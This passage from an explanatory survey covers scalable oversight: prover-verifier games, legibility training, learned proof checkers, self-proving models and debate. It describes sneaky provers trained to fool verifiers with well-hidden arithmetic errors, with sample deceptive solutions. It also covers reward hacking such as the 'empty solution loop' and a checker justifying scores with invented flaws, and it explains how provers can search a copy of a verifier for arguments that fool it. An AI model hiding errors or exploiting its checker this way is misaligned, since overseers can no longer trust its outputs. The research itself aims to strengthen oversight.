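With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.13 if the correct solution scores 2 points higher and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. (The paper's formula omits the minus sign.) Only the difference between the two scores affects this loss, so learning which problems are hard does not reduce it. An added penalty on large scores keeps them centred on zero. In preliminary trials, an ordinary classification loss led to much the same behaviour.

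### Three ways to reward the prover

Kirchner and colleagues compared three rewards for the prover, and the most successful was one they call "signed relative convincingness". It subtracts the average score of a batch of solutions from each solution's score. If the difference is positive, the solution earns that amount if it fits the prover's role and loses that amount if it doesn't. If the difference is zero or negative, the solution earns −1 whether or not it fits.

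Under the second reward, "correctness-gated convincingness", a solution that fits the role earns its score, and one that doesn't earns −2, which is lower than almost any score.

With the third reward, the prover has no roles and its reward is its score. This resembles the usual way of training language models on human preferences, where a model learns to maximise the score it gets from another model that imitates human judges. Kirchner and colleagues call training with this reward "iterative Goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

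Suppose the prover writes four solutions in the sneaky role, and their average score is zero. The three rewards would be:

| Solution | Score | Convincingness first | Role first | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect, very convincing | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct, fairly convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Incorrect, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |

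The role-first reward scores any incorrect solution above any correct one, so a sneaky prover can immediately gain a lot of reward by making blatant mistakes. In training with this reward, the prover's accuracy dropped quickly while its convincingness rose slowly. The convincingness-first reward scores a blatant mistake below a fairly convincing correct solution, so the prover has to keep its solutions plausible while it learns to make them incorrect.

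If helpful and sneaky solutions differ in style, the verifier can learn to tell them apart without checking the arithmetic. Kirchner and colleagues tested for this by training a very small model to guess which role had produced a solution. With the convincingness-first reward, its guesses were almost perfect by the end of the first round but only about as good as chance in the last. With the role-first reward, it could easily tell the roles apart in every round, and the number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier did not rise consistently.

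The comparison slightly favored the convincingness-first reward, because Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for that reward and then used the same mixture for the role-first reward. The role-first reward might have done better with a mixture tuned for it.

The successful reward also departs from the theory. Theorem 1 in the paper, the version of the verifier-first theorem mentioned earlier, requires every solution that fits the prover's role to earn more than every solution that doesn't. The role-first reward in the table meets this condition, but the convincingness-first reward does not. When the role calls for incorrect solutions, an unconvincing incorrect solution earns −1, less than the −0.5 for a fairly convincing correct one.

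The verifier's training also does not account for the prover's best reply, because it uses only provers from earlier rounds. The theorem is therefore little more than a reason to try the experiments, which have to be judged by their results.

### The verifier's size and its resistance to attack

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family as both prover and verifier, and measured their relative size by pretraining compute. Training went well when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. In each round, the prover became more convincing in both its helpful and sneaky roles. The sneaky prover eventually wrote incorrect solutions that scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, but it needed more training steps to do so in later rounds.

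When the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training was unstable and the provers became weak and hard to follow. One problem asked for the age of a girl's father, and the correct answer was 45. The prover repeatedly wrote that it would introduce useful notation, then answered "385 dollars". A verifier this small may be unable to tell good reasoning from bad, in which case its scores would not reward sensible writing.

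When the verifier was as large as the prover, the provers were accurate but their solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that is very similar to it. A large verifier may also accept text that people can't follow, which would put less pressure on the prover to write clearly. But Kirchner and colleagues had tuned the training only for a verifier one thousandth the prover's size, and they concede that better settings might have made it work at the other sizes.

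The sneaky prover may have needed a growing number of steps only because it shares weights with the helpful prover, whose training was changing those weights in another direction. To rule this out, Kirchner and colleagues froze the verifiers and trained separate provers whose only task was to fool them, running one attack with each of the three rewards. The two attacks with a sneaky role counted as successful when 95 per cent of the attacker's answers were wrong and these wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The score-only attack counted as successful when maximising the score had pushed the prover's accuracy below 20 per cent.

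The attacks generally took longer against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. When the verifier had one hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack on a verifier from after the initial round succeeded within the 8,000-step limit. When it had one thousandth, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4, the last of the five rounds.

In another test, the verifier had to pick the best solution from a set in which exactly half were correct. Random picks would be right half the time, however large the set. Larger sets are harder for a flawed verifier because they are more likely to contain an incorrect solution that it overrates. Verifiers from later rounds did better on this test. These results show that the verifier became harder to fool, but they don't rule out a prover that could fool it easily.

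The score-only reward also made verifiers more robust against score-only attacks, but their resistance to the other two attacks rose only in some cases.

The sneaky prover's mistakes also changed. In one problem from the initial round, a student has three hours for three exams and spends 45 minutes on one and twice as long on another. The solution adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. In a problem from round 3, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution sets out every step clearly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, an error that a hurried reader could easily miss. The flatmates therefore buy four gallons instead of three, and each pays $100 instead of $75.

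To measure the change, Kirchner and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate small portions of incorrect solutions. In later rounds the average rating rose, but the worst portion of each solution still got a very low rating. The sneaky prover had learned to put its mistake in one place and keep the rest sound. It did not always do this, since another published solution from round 3 depends on November having 11 days.

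### What people could check

In the main human experiment, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements on solutions from the helpful prover, the starting model and the model trained for correctness alone. Each contractor saw a random selection with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, had 45 seconds for each, and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. Kirchner and colleagues discarded the answers of four contractors who did no better than chance. They also left out about a third of the problems in each round because a prover's solutions to them were all correct or all incorrect.

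The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly in later rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and many more of them were correct. They were also much easier to check than solutions produced by correctness training. Legibility must have dropped in the early rounds, because it rose in later rounds but only reached the starting model's level at the end.

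The effect on people is still notable, because the contractors had no part in the training and the prover could have learned to score well with the small verifier in ways that meant nothing to a human reader. The result surprised Kirchner and colleagues.

The incorrect solutions in this experiment were the helpful prover's own mistakes, not attempts to deceive. The only human data on sneaky solutions comes from an earlier pilot in which ten people had one minute to judge each solution. They judged sneaky solutions fairly accurately at first and less accurately in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot was flawed because participants saw the rounds in order over about a month. If participants grew tired or bored, their accuracy would have fallen even if the solutions were equally deceptive throughout, and if they learned to spot tricks, that would have hidden part of the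 decline.

Taken at face value, the pilot results show that the small verifier became harder to fool during training, but people seem to have become easier to fool, because the sneaky prover improved and they weren't trained to keep up. Kirchner and colleagues point out that such a prover could supply flawed solutions for training models that look for errors; however, releasing it by accident could do harm.

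The same pilot included solutions from provers trained with the score-only reward, and people were no better at judging these in later rounds. A verifier can thus become harder to exploit without visibly helping human readers, though the evidence is weak because the pilot had ten participants and the same design flaw.

The solutions were also short and standardised. All the results come from one dataset of easy problems, and the prover had seen some of the training problems before the experiment. Kirchner and colleagues expect the method to work in any field with a finite set of possible answers, but it needs a written argument to check. People can easily recognise a face, for example, but would struggle to write down why it belongs to a particular person.

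The method also needs ground-truth labels. The verifier learns from them which solutions to accept, and the trainer uses them to check whether the prover has fitted its role. Such labels are easy to get for grade-school maths but often missing in practice. Here they cover only the final answer, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out counts as correct in training. The contractors, however, were told to judge whether the whole solution was valid.

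### The legibility tax

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained for correctness alone, about 60 per cent compared with about 80 per cent, according to Kim and Lee. Kirchner and colleagues call such a loss a legibility tax, a term they take from their co-author Jan Leike. If the loss were always this large, developers would have a strong incentive not to train models for checkability.

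Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their figures exaggerated the legibility tax because their prover had to work out the answer and present it in the same text, whereas a person usually works through a hard problem on scratch paper before writing a clean version. They suggested training one model to find the answer and another to turn its working into something readable, which would also avoid putting training pressure on the reasoning itself.

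Kim and Lee built such a system. A solver learns only to reach correct answers, and then its weights stay fixed. A translator reads the problem and the solver's working and writes a solution for the verifier. Like the prover in the original game, the translator has two roles. As the faithful translator, it must argue convincingly for the solver's answer, whether right or wrong. As the sneaky translator, it is given the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

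Kirchner and colleagues call a prover complete only if it solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts every solution. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the correct solutions. Their definition seems better because a system can give excellent proofs for the problems it solves while failing at others, and users would want to know separately how well it solves problems and how well it proves its solutions.

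The new definition creates a problem when the solver is wrong, because the faithful and sneaky translators then both write solutions that support incorrect answers. In the theoretical game, the faithful translator should make its solution as convincing as it can. The reward used in training instead turns the convincingness score into a penalty. For above-average scores, the penalty grows with the score, but with four translations in a group it always stays below the 2 points deducted for a below-average score. The faithful translator therefore does best when its solution for a wrong answer is only slightly more convincing than average.

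Kim and Lee tested four systems on 1,024 grade-school problems:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

Translation lost about one correct answer in a thousand, while the ordinary game lowered accuracy by almost 35 percentage points compared with the solver.

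But the design makes it hard for the translator to lose accuracy, because its prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with that answer. It did so 99.8 per cent of the time, which mostly shows that it could copy a number. Accuracy would be just as high if the text above the answer were useless, so the translator's value depends on whether that text is easier to check.

Kim and Lee did not test this with people. They observe that the translations became shorter and more structured over eight rounds. In their example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The untrained translator gives a wordy solution that works out 3 × 42 = 126, then adds 42 and 126 to get 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator states that yesterday's number was 42, works out that today's was 126, and gives the answer as 168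 without showing the addition.

The sneaky translator's solution from the same round has the same two steps and differs mainly in its final answer, 126. A reader can only tell which solution is right by noticing that the question asks for a total and doing the sum. Kim and Lee see an improvement because the text gets to the point, but it no longer includes the one step that separates the correct answer from the incorrect one. This single example may not be typical, but it shows why shorter, tidier text is a poor substitute for a human test.

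The comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven, because the translator could read the solver's working first, while the prover in the ordinary game had to write its polished solution straight away. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this lack of prior reasoning may have been another main cause of the tax. A fairer baseline would let the prover reason privately before writing its proof, with both parts trained together. If that prover matched the solver's accuracy, a separate translator would be unnecessary.

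The models were small and old for 2026. The solver and translator were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and the verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. A verifier with half a billion parameters brought little visible improvement in legibility. The base model solved fewer than one problem in ten, whereas OpenAI's provers started out fairly good at such problems. A weak model has to learn arithmetic and presentation at the same time, which may be why its legibility tax was so much larger than the 20 points in the original study.

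Separating the answer from its presentation has its own drawback, because the reader sees a justification written after the fact, which may not resemble how the solver reached its answer. This hardly matters for a maths problem, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the solver was trying to do.

### Proof writers and learned checkers

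Several later projects train a model that writes solutions together with a model that checks them, mostly to get better solutions. *RL Tango* (2025) alternates between training the writer and training the checker, which comments in words on each step of a solution. Neither model is given the sneaky role of writing wrong solutions that fool the checker.

Without an adversary, the writer and checker can help each other earn reward without improving the solutions. *V₁* (2026), which trains on solutions that either pass or fail a set of test cases, warns of an "empty solution loop". If the checker practises on pairs in which both solutions are wrong, the writer may start to produce empty or obviously wrong answers. The checker earns a high reward for correctly rejecting them, so training favours worthless solutions that are easy to judge. *V₁* also rewards the checker only when its score, which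 runs from 0 to 1, is within 0.2 of the truth, so it can't earn reward by answering 0.5 every time.

The most ambitious of these systems works with proofs instead of final answers. An answer key is little help in judging a proof, because the statement to be proved is already known and only the reasoning is being judged. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a checker for proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. The team collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them as 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for a failure. The checker learned to list a proof's flaws and predict the mathematicians' score.

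Because the checker's reward depended only on its score, it could correctly give a bad proof a 0, justify the score with flaws that were not there, and still receive the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians rate the checker's criticisms as well, and used the ratings to train a second checker that judges whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. After they added its verdict to the first checker's reward, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. The second checker measured this improvement, so part of it could come from the first checker learning to write criticisms that the second rates highly, rather than more accurate ones.

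Shao and colleagues then trained the proof writer to get high scores from the checker. The writer also had to assess its own proof, and this assessment counted for 24 per cent of its reward. A worthless proof that the writer rated as perfect would earn nothing, but one with an accurate account of its flaws could earn 0.24. They added the self-assessment because a model asked to write and judge a proof in one go tended to rate it correct even when the separate checker could easily find flaws.

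As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find and the mathematicians took longer to label its proofs, so Shao and colleagues gradually automated the labelling. The checker reviewed each new proof many times, and further checks tested whether the flaws it reported were real. If enough of the reviews giving the lowest score were confirmed, the proof received that score. If no review found a genuine flaw, the proof counted as correct. Shao and colleagues discarded uncertain cases or sent them to a person. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels completely, and they report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

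This reduces the need for ground-truth labels, but it works only if the checker catches each kind of flaw at least occasionally. If the checker always misses one kind of flaw, the procedure labels proofs with that flaw as correct and trains the next checker to accept them. Extra attempts don't help then, for the same reason that repetition doesn't help a verifier that is always fooled by the same message.

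The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. It wrote and revised many proofs for each problem and checked each proof 64 times. Mathematicians confirmed the results, so the scores do not depend on the model's own checks. These results are much stronger evidence than those on grade-school arithmetic that a learned checker can guide a prover on hard problems.

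Shao and colleagues' work is not evidence about weak verifiers, because their writer starts from the checker's weights and a single model ends up doing both jobs. In the OpenAI experiments, training against a verifier as large as the prover produced accurate provers whose work was hard to read. Shao and colleagues instructed their writer to be easy to follow, but they didn't measure whether non-experts or smaller models could check its proofs, and they didn't train a sneaky prover. Apart from the self-assessment, their writer's reward is the score-only reward from the OpenAI study, with a checker that is retrained as the writer improves.

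*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) moves further from the idea of a weak verifier by using a 20-billion-parameter model to grade a 4-billion-parameter proof writer. The grader stays fixed during training and has a marking scheme for each problem, written by Gemini 3 Pro, that awards up to 7 points for specific steps. The proof writer first learned to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2 and then trained for high marks from the grader. On one set of olympiad problems, imitation raised its score from 20 to 40 per cent, and training against the grader added almost nothing. On another set, imitation raised its score from 20 to 33 per cent, and training against the grader raised it to 45 per cent.

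A member of the team with long experience of judging machine-written proofs found the model's proofs well structured, explicit and easier to follow than those of other small open models. This reader mostly agreed with an automated judge, Gemini 3 Pro, and found no clear sign that the model had learned to exploit it. But the model had trained against a different grader, so any tricks specific to that grader could have gone unnoticed. It is also impossible to tell from one person's reading of a sample which effects came from the grader and which from imitating DeepSeek's proofs.

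The same reader observed that Nomos-1, a larger model with a terser style, could write elegant proofs, but that their brevity made hidden mistakes harder to find.

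## What guarantee is left when the verifier is learned from examples?

Suppose a developer trains a verifier, freezes it, and tests it on 3,000 random false claims, with the prover from training arguing for each one. The verifier rejects them all. If it accepted 0.1 per cent of such claims on average, the chance of this result would be about 5 per cent (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). The developer can be 95 per cent confident that the verifier accepts less than about 0.1 per cent of false claims argued by this prover and drawn in the same way.

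This bound applies to claims from the same source and arguments from the same prover. Suppose that for every false claim, one in 10,000 of this prover's possible arguments would persuade the verifier. The test then has about a 74 per cent chance of missing the flaw. But a prover with a copy of the verifier can try out arguments before it sends one. It has a 63 per cent chance of finding a persuasive argument within 10,000 attempts, and over 99 per cent within 50,000. If the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same argument, sending one that has already worked on the copy raises the verifier's error on that claim from 0.01 per cent to 100 per cent.

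More random tests lower the bound only slowly. A bound of one in a million requires 3 million tests without an error. A prover that can use the verifier's gradients also doesn't have to search for errors at random. Attacks on frozen verifiers, like those of Anil and colleagues and of Kirchner and colleagues, come closer to the worst case, but a failed attack rules out only the errors that attack could have found. The sum-check bound of 2/101, by contrast, holds for every false total and every prover.

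### When a low average error limits the worst error

Hammond and Adam-Day ask when ordinary training, which lowers the average loss on labelled examples, also limits the loss on the worst input. Their Proposition 9 gives two conditions, both about pairs of a prover strategy and a verifier strategy.

- Worst-case uniform convergence: given enough random examples, the worst loss over all inputs is at most slightly higher than the worst loss in the training data. This must hold for every pair of strategies at once.
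- Worst-case robustness: the pair with the lowest average loss on the training data has a worst loss on that data within some margin ρ of the lowest possible.

If both conditions hold, then with high probability the trained pair's worst loss over all inputs exceeds the lowest that any pair could achieve by at most ρ plus a small error. The bound follows because uniform convergence keeps the trained pair's worst loss over all inputs close to its worst loss in the data. Robustness keeps the pair's worst loss in the data within ρ of the lowest that any pair achieves there. That lowest value can't exceed the lowest worst loss over all inputs, because the data are only some of the inputs.

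A developer can check the robustness condition on the training data. If the trained verifier makes no errors there, its worst loss on that data is zero, and so is the margin. Large networks can often achieve this, so nearly all the difficulty is in uniform convergence, which concerns inputs the developer has not seen.

Hammond and Adam-Day prove that uniform convergence holds if the inputs form a bounded, closed space and the loss changes only gradually from one input to the next. They cover the space with small balls and collect examples until every ball contains one. The worst input is then close to some example, so its loss can't be much higher than that example's.

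Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and moving the input by some distance changes the loss by at most that distance. To find the worst loss to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, the paper's formula requires 51 examples. For inputs of ten such numbers, it requires about 260 billion. For inputs of 100 numbers, one for each pixel in a small FindThePlus image, it requires about 2 × 10¹⁰².

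For programs, the loss doesn't change gradually at all. A verifier that accepts both a working program and a copy with one of Hammond and Adam-Day's typical seven-edit bugs has a loss of 0 on one and 1 on the other, so its loss can rise by at least 1/7 per edit. With the same precision of 0.1, the balls would then have a radius of at most 0.35 edits, so each would contain a single program. The training data would have to include every possible program. (The lemma is stated for regression problems, where the right answer is a number that may itself change gradually.)

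A developer would have difficulty showing that a particular large network is smooth enough. Multiplying the bounds for each layer gives a bound on how much the network amplifies a small change in its input. But if each of 50 layers might double the change, the product is about 10¹⁵, and the balls would be far too small to fill with examples. Testing more inputs wouldn't prove smoothness either, because a sharp jump could lie between the tested ones.

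The same lemma contains another condition that would connect average and worst losses more directly: bad inputs are never rare. Suppose that, for any strategies, at least a fifth of inputs have a loss within 0.05 of the worst. An average loss of 0.01 then implies a worst loss of at most 0.10, since a higher worst loss would push the average above 0.01. A verifier can easily break this condition, as the bold rule from earlier does by failing on one input in a thousand, and random testing is bad at finding such rare flaws.

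Even when its conditions hold, Proposition 9 covers only the worst input for the prover and verifier that were trained together. It does not establish soundness, which has to hold for every prover. Hammond and Adam-Day offer it as a rough indication of when training on the average case might be enough, and they call worst-case optimisation "inherently intractable" for extremely complex real-world settings.

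### An adversary that picks the inputs

Proposition 10 replaces the fixed dataset with a third player, an adversary that picks one true claim and one false claim, trying to maximize the verifier's total error on them. The prover's and verifier's losses now depend only on those two claims. The verifier commits first, then the prover, then the adversary. If the adversary always finds the worst true claim and the worst false claim, the losses are the worst-case losses of the original game, so the two games have the same approximate equilibria.

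This could make training much more efficient. With random examples, the bold rule's bad input would come up about once in a thousand draws, but the adversary would present it every time until the verifier corrected the flaw.

However, the proposition requires the adversary to find the worst inputs exactly, even though it lets the prover and verifier fall somewhat short of their best. A neural network trained as the adversary could miss those inputs. Someone also has to know the correct label for each input the adversary picks. If the claim is that a program is correct, the adversary could create a false claim by planting a bug and showing a test that the program fails. Certifying that a newly written program is correct is much harder. If the adversary can only pick correct programs that people have already certified, training again relies on a fixed dataset for the true claims.

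### Learning to reject every wrong argument

Some theorists aim for a guarantee between the average and the worst case. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines a "trustable" verifier, which must be reliable for any argument about a problem drawn from a fixed distribution. The prover may search for the most misleading argument, but it can't choose the problem. In the strictest version, the verifier must reject a wrong argument at its first incorrect step. In exchange, the verifier may be allowed to reject some correct arguments.

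A counting argument shows how examples could support such a guarantee. Suppose the learner has a million candidate verifiers, at least one of them perfect, and discards any that accepts even one wrong argument for any example problem. If wrong arguments can fool a candidate on more than 1 per cent of problems, it has about a 4 in 100 million chance of surviving 1,700 examples. Across all million candidates, the chance that any such candidate survives is below 5 per cent.

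The number of examples grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2 to the power 16 million possible settings, for which the same calculation gives about 1.1 billion examples. That might be feasible, but for each example the learner must also establish that a candidate rejects every wrong argument, which again requires solving the search problem.

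*Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies verifiers that keep learning while in use, as solution writers adapt to their verdicts. The goal is to limit the total number of mistakes, counting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. Suppose a learner starts with the same million candidates, is told the correct verdict after each decision, and removes the candidates that were wrong. If it follows the majority of the remaining candidates, each mistake removes at least half of them, so it makes at most 19 mistakes, some of which may be wrong acceptances. If it accepts only when all the remaining candidates agree, it never accepts a wrong solution, but it may reject up to 999,999 correct ones.

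The steepness of this trade-off depends on the class of verifiers. *Verify to Amplify* shows that for some classes, once the limit on wrong acceptances falls below a critical level, no finite limit on wrong rejections can be guaranteed. It also proves that a verifier can need vastly more examples to learn by imitating records of a perfect verifier than by getting feedback on its own verdicts. Both results assume that the feedback is accurate and that the class contains a good verifier. The paper leaves noisy human feedback to future work.

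### A verifier that people write

The alternative is to keep the verifier fixed and train only the prover. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum call a model self-proving if it answers a question and then convinces a hand-written verifier that the answer is right. A mathematical proof bounds the verifier's soundness error, the probability that it accepts a wrong answer, by *s* for every input and every prover, even a prover that knows the verifier's code.

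The model's success is measured only on average, by its *verifiability*, which is the probability that the verifier accepts its answer over inputs from a given distribution and the model's own random choices. A model with verifiability β gives correct answers with probability at least β − *s*, because the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most *s*. On unfamiliar inputs, the model may fail to prove its answers more often, but the limit on wrong acceptances stays the same.

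Amit and colleagues test this on the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6. The proof is a pair of multipliers, −1 and 3, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The verifier can check that 6 divides both numbers and that the sum is right. A model that answered 12 would fail the first check because 12 doesn't divide 30. A model that answered 3 would pass the first check but fail the second, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6. No wrong answer can pass both checks, so the soundness error is zero.

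They train the model in three ways.

- *Transcript learning* has the model imitate conversations in which an honest prover convinced the verifier.
- *Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback* has the model write its own answers and proofs, and reinforces those the verifier accepts. A model that never succeeds learns nothing this way, so it needs some ability to prove its answers at the start.
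- *Annotated transcript learning* adds intermediate steps to the transcripts. For 84 and 30 these would come from Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder (24, then 6).

The results for a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters were:

| Training | Correct | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
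| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Out of 1,000 answers, the model trained on answers alone gets about two wrong, and a user can't tell which. The annotated model gets about 14 wrong, but the verifier rejects all of them. It also rejects about 26 correct answers that lack a valid proof. The 960 it accepts are certain to be right. For some purposes, the annotated model is clearly better, despite its lower accuracy.

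Verifier feedback took four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for either kind of transcript learning. The size of its benefit is unclear because the paper gives the starting level as 40 per cent in one place and 48 per cent in another, while the table suggests 60.3 per cent. The annotated models did more than copy the steps they had seen. Each model's examples showed steps only up to a cut-off, yet it proved more answers than it could have if it had failed on every pair that needed more steps.

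The experiment tests whether a model can learn to produce proofs, but the verifier could have computed the greatest common divisors without the model, since Euclid's algorithm takes fewer than twenty divisions for numbers this small.

For harder problems, honest transcripts may be difficult to obtain. If the proof system is doubly efficient, the developer can run the honest prover. Otherwise, the developer may be able to work backwards. For example, to produce a prime *p* together with the factors of *p* − 1, the developer can choose the factors 2, 3 and 7, multiply them to get 42, and test whether 43 is prime. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on examples made this way may learn patterns specific to the generator instead of a general skill.

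Transcript learning also provably converges if the training objective has a simple shape with no false peaks. The bound on the number of samples it needs grows with the square of the proof's length and the inverse square of the permitted error. The assumption about the objective does not hold for deep networks in general. If it failed, the model would be less able to prove its answers, but soundness would not be affected.

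According to Amit and colleagues, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which is now widespread, implements their verifier-feedback method. It doesn't automatically provide the soundness guarantee. If the checker compares answers with a key, it can't be used on new questions, and if it runs a set of tests, a wrong program may pass them all.

### Checking a model that someone else trained

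Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff introduced a third approach in 2021, called PAC verification after "probably approximately correct" learning. The verifier checks whether a whole model, trained by a prover with more data or better access to data, is nearly as good as the best model in some class.

Testing the prover's model on fresh examples shows how accurate it is, but not whether a much better model exists. Suppose a device has 1,000 switches and a lamp, and some rule based on only five of the switches predicts the lamp correctly 95 per cent of the time. The prover offers a rule that is right 80 per cent of the time. The verifier can confirm the 80 per cent with a modest number of random examples, but it can't look for the better rule by trying every set of five switches, because there are about 8 × 10¹² of them.

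*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) gives a protocol for such rules, which theorists call *k*-juntas because they depend on only *k* of the *n* input bits. The verifier needs a number of random examples proportional to 2 to the power *k*, regardless of *n*. For five switches, that is some multiple of 32, and the multiple is the same even if the device has a million switches. With high probability, the verifier outputs a rule whose error is close to the lowest possible if the prover is honest, and does not accept a much worse rule if the prover is dishonest, however powerful that prover is.

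The result requires that every setting of the switches be equally likely in the verifier's examples, that the prover be able to try any setting, and that the verifier trust its own examples. In real data, all combinations are rarely equally likely, and a prover can't always try the one it wants. A hospital, for example, can't produce a patient with an arbitrary combination of symptoms.

Gur and colleagues also require the honest prover to be efficient. They show that the problem is trivial without this requirement, because a constant number of labelled examples would be enough for any class of yes-or-no functions and any distribution.

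### What each approach can promise

| Approach | Holds for every prover | Holds only on average | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned verifier | Nothing, without further assumptions | Few errors on claims and arguments like those in testing | Tasks with labelled examples but no exact definition of a right answer |
| Hand-written verifier with a self-proving model | A limit on wrong acceptances for each input | How often the model proves its answers | Tasks with an exact definition and an efficient proof system |
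| PAC verification | An accepted model is close to the best in its class | The accepted model's own accuracy | Outsourced learning, where the verifier has some trusted data |

PAC verification could at most certify that a learned verifier has nearly the lowest average error in its class. That certificate would hold against any dishonest trainer, but it can't make the verifier sound, because a prover could still search for the remaining errors once the verifier was in use.

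The hand-written approach also applies outside mathematics. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes an organiser who checks a conference schedule against fixed records of what speakers and rooms require. If there are 50 requirements and the organiser picks one at random, a schedule with a conflict fails the check at least 2 per cent of the time, however the language model defends the schedule. Zhang and colleagues contrast such bounds, which come from the structure of the task, with bounds that come from calibrating a checker on labelled data, which depend on how well the data represent later use.

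People can write exact checks for some requirements of a program requested in ordinary English, such as that its output is in alphabetical order. But a learned verifier or a person has to judge whether the program does what the customer had in mind, so the guarantee for the whole program can be no stronger than the guarantee for that judgement.

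## Do two opposing provers help when people must judge?

The sum-check protocol needs a formula for every step of a computation, but nobody can write a formula for whether a contract clause is fair. Theorists represent such a step with a human-judgement oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to questions of limited length. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) count every question the verifier asks the oracle as a use of human effort, because in practice a person has to answer it. One of their examples is an AI system that drafts laws and contracts. A misplaced comma can cost a company or government millions, so every passage matters, but having experts read every draft in full during training would be far too expensive.

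Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a verifier can still cheaply check a computation that consults this oracle if two provers compete to convince it.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on a zero-sum game between two debaters. Both debaters answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things.

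In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The tree below adds a second reply that Alice might have made.

- Alice: Alaska.
  - Bob: Bali, which is warmer.
    - Alice: Your passport won't arrive in time for Bali.
      - Bob: The express service takes only two weeks.
    - Alice: Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer.
      - Bob: It is February.

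If these are Alice's only replies, she loses on both branches, so she should not have opened with Alaska. The judge can learn this without seeing the whole tree, because a strong debater picks its best branch. If Alice loses on the branch she chose, she would probably have lost on the other one too. She can't win by switching to Hawaii, because that concedes that Bali is better than Alaska.

The judge should not stop the debate as soon as they feel sure, because Bali looks like the obvious choice after Bob's first statement but impossible after Alice's reply. The debate ends when one side expects that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind.

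Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many prime numbers there are in some range, where the judge's task is exact. Suppose Alice claims there are seven from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

1. Alice divides her total into four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second figure.
2. Alice claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the second figure.
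3. Alice claims one prime from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob disputes the second figure.
4. Alice claims that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob disputes the second claim, and the judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5.

Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but her figures for the two halves must add up to her total, so if the total is false, at least one of those figures is false too. Each round halves the range, so a debate over all numbers of up to 100 binary digits, about 10³⁰ of them, takes 100 rounds. The judge does some addition and checks one number.

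A claim that Alice can win a debate has the form "there is a statement by Alice such that for every reply by Bob there is a statement by Alice ...", like the claims about board games in Shamir's theorem. Irving and colleagues use this to prove that a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, given ideal play and a polynomial number of statements. A single prover and a verifier with random coins can also do this, but debate doesn't require coins or polynomials. Because the judge checks the last step directly, that step can be a question that a person answers.

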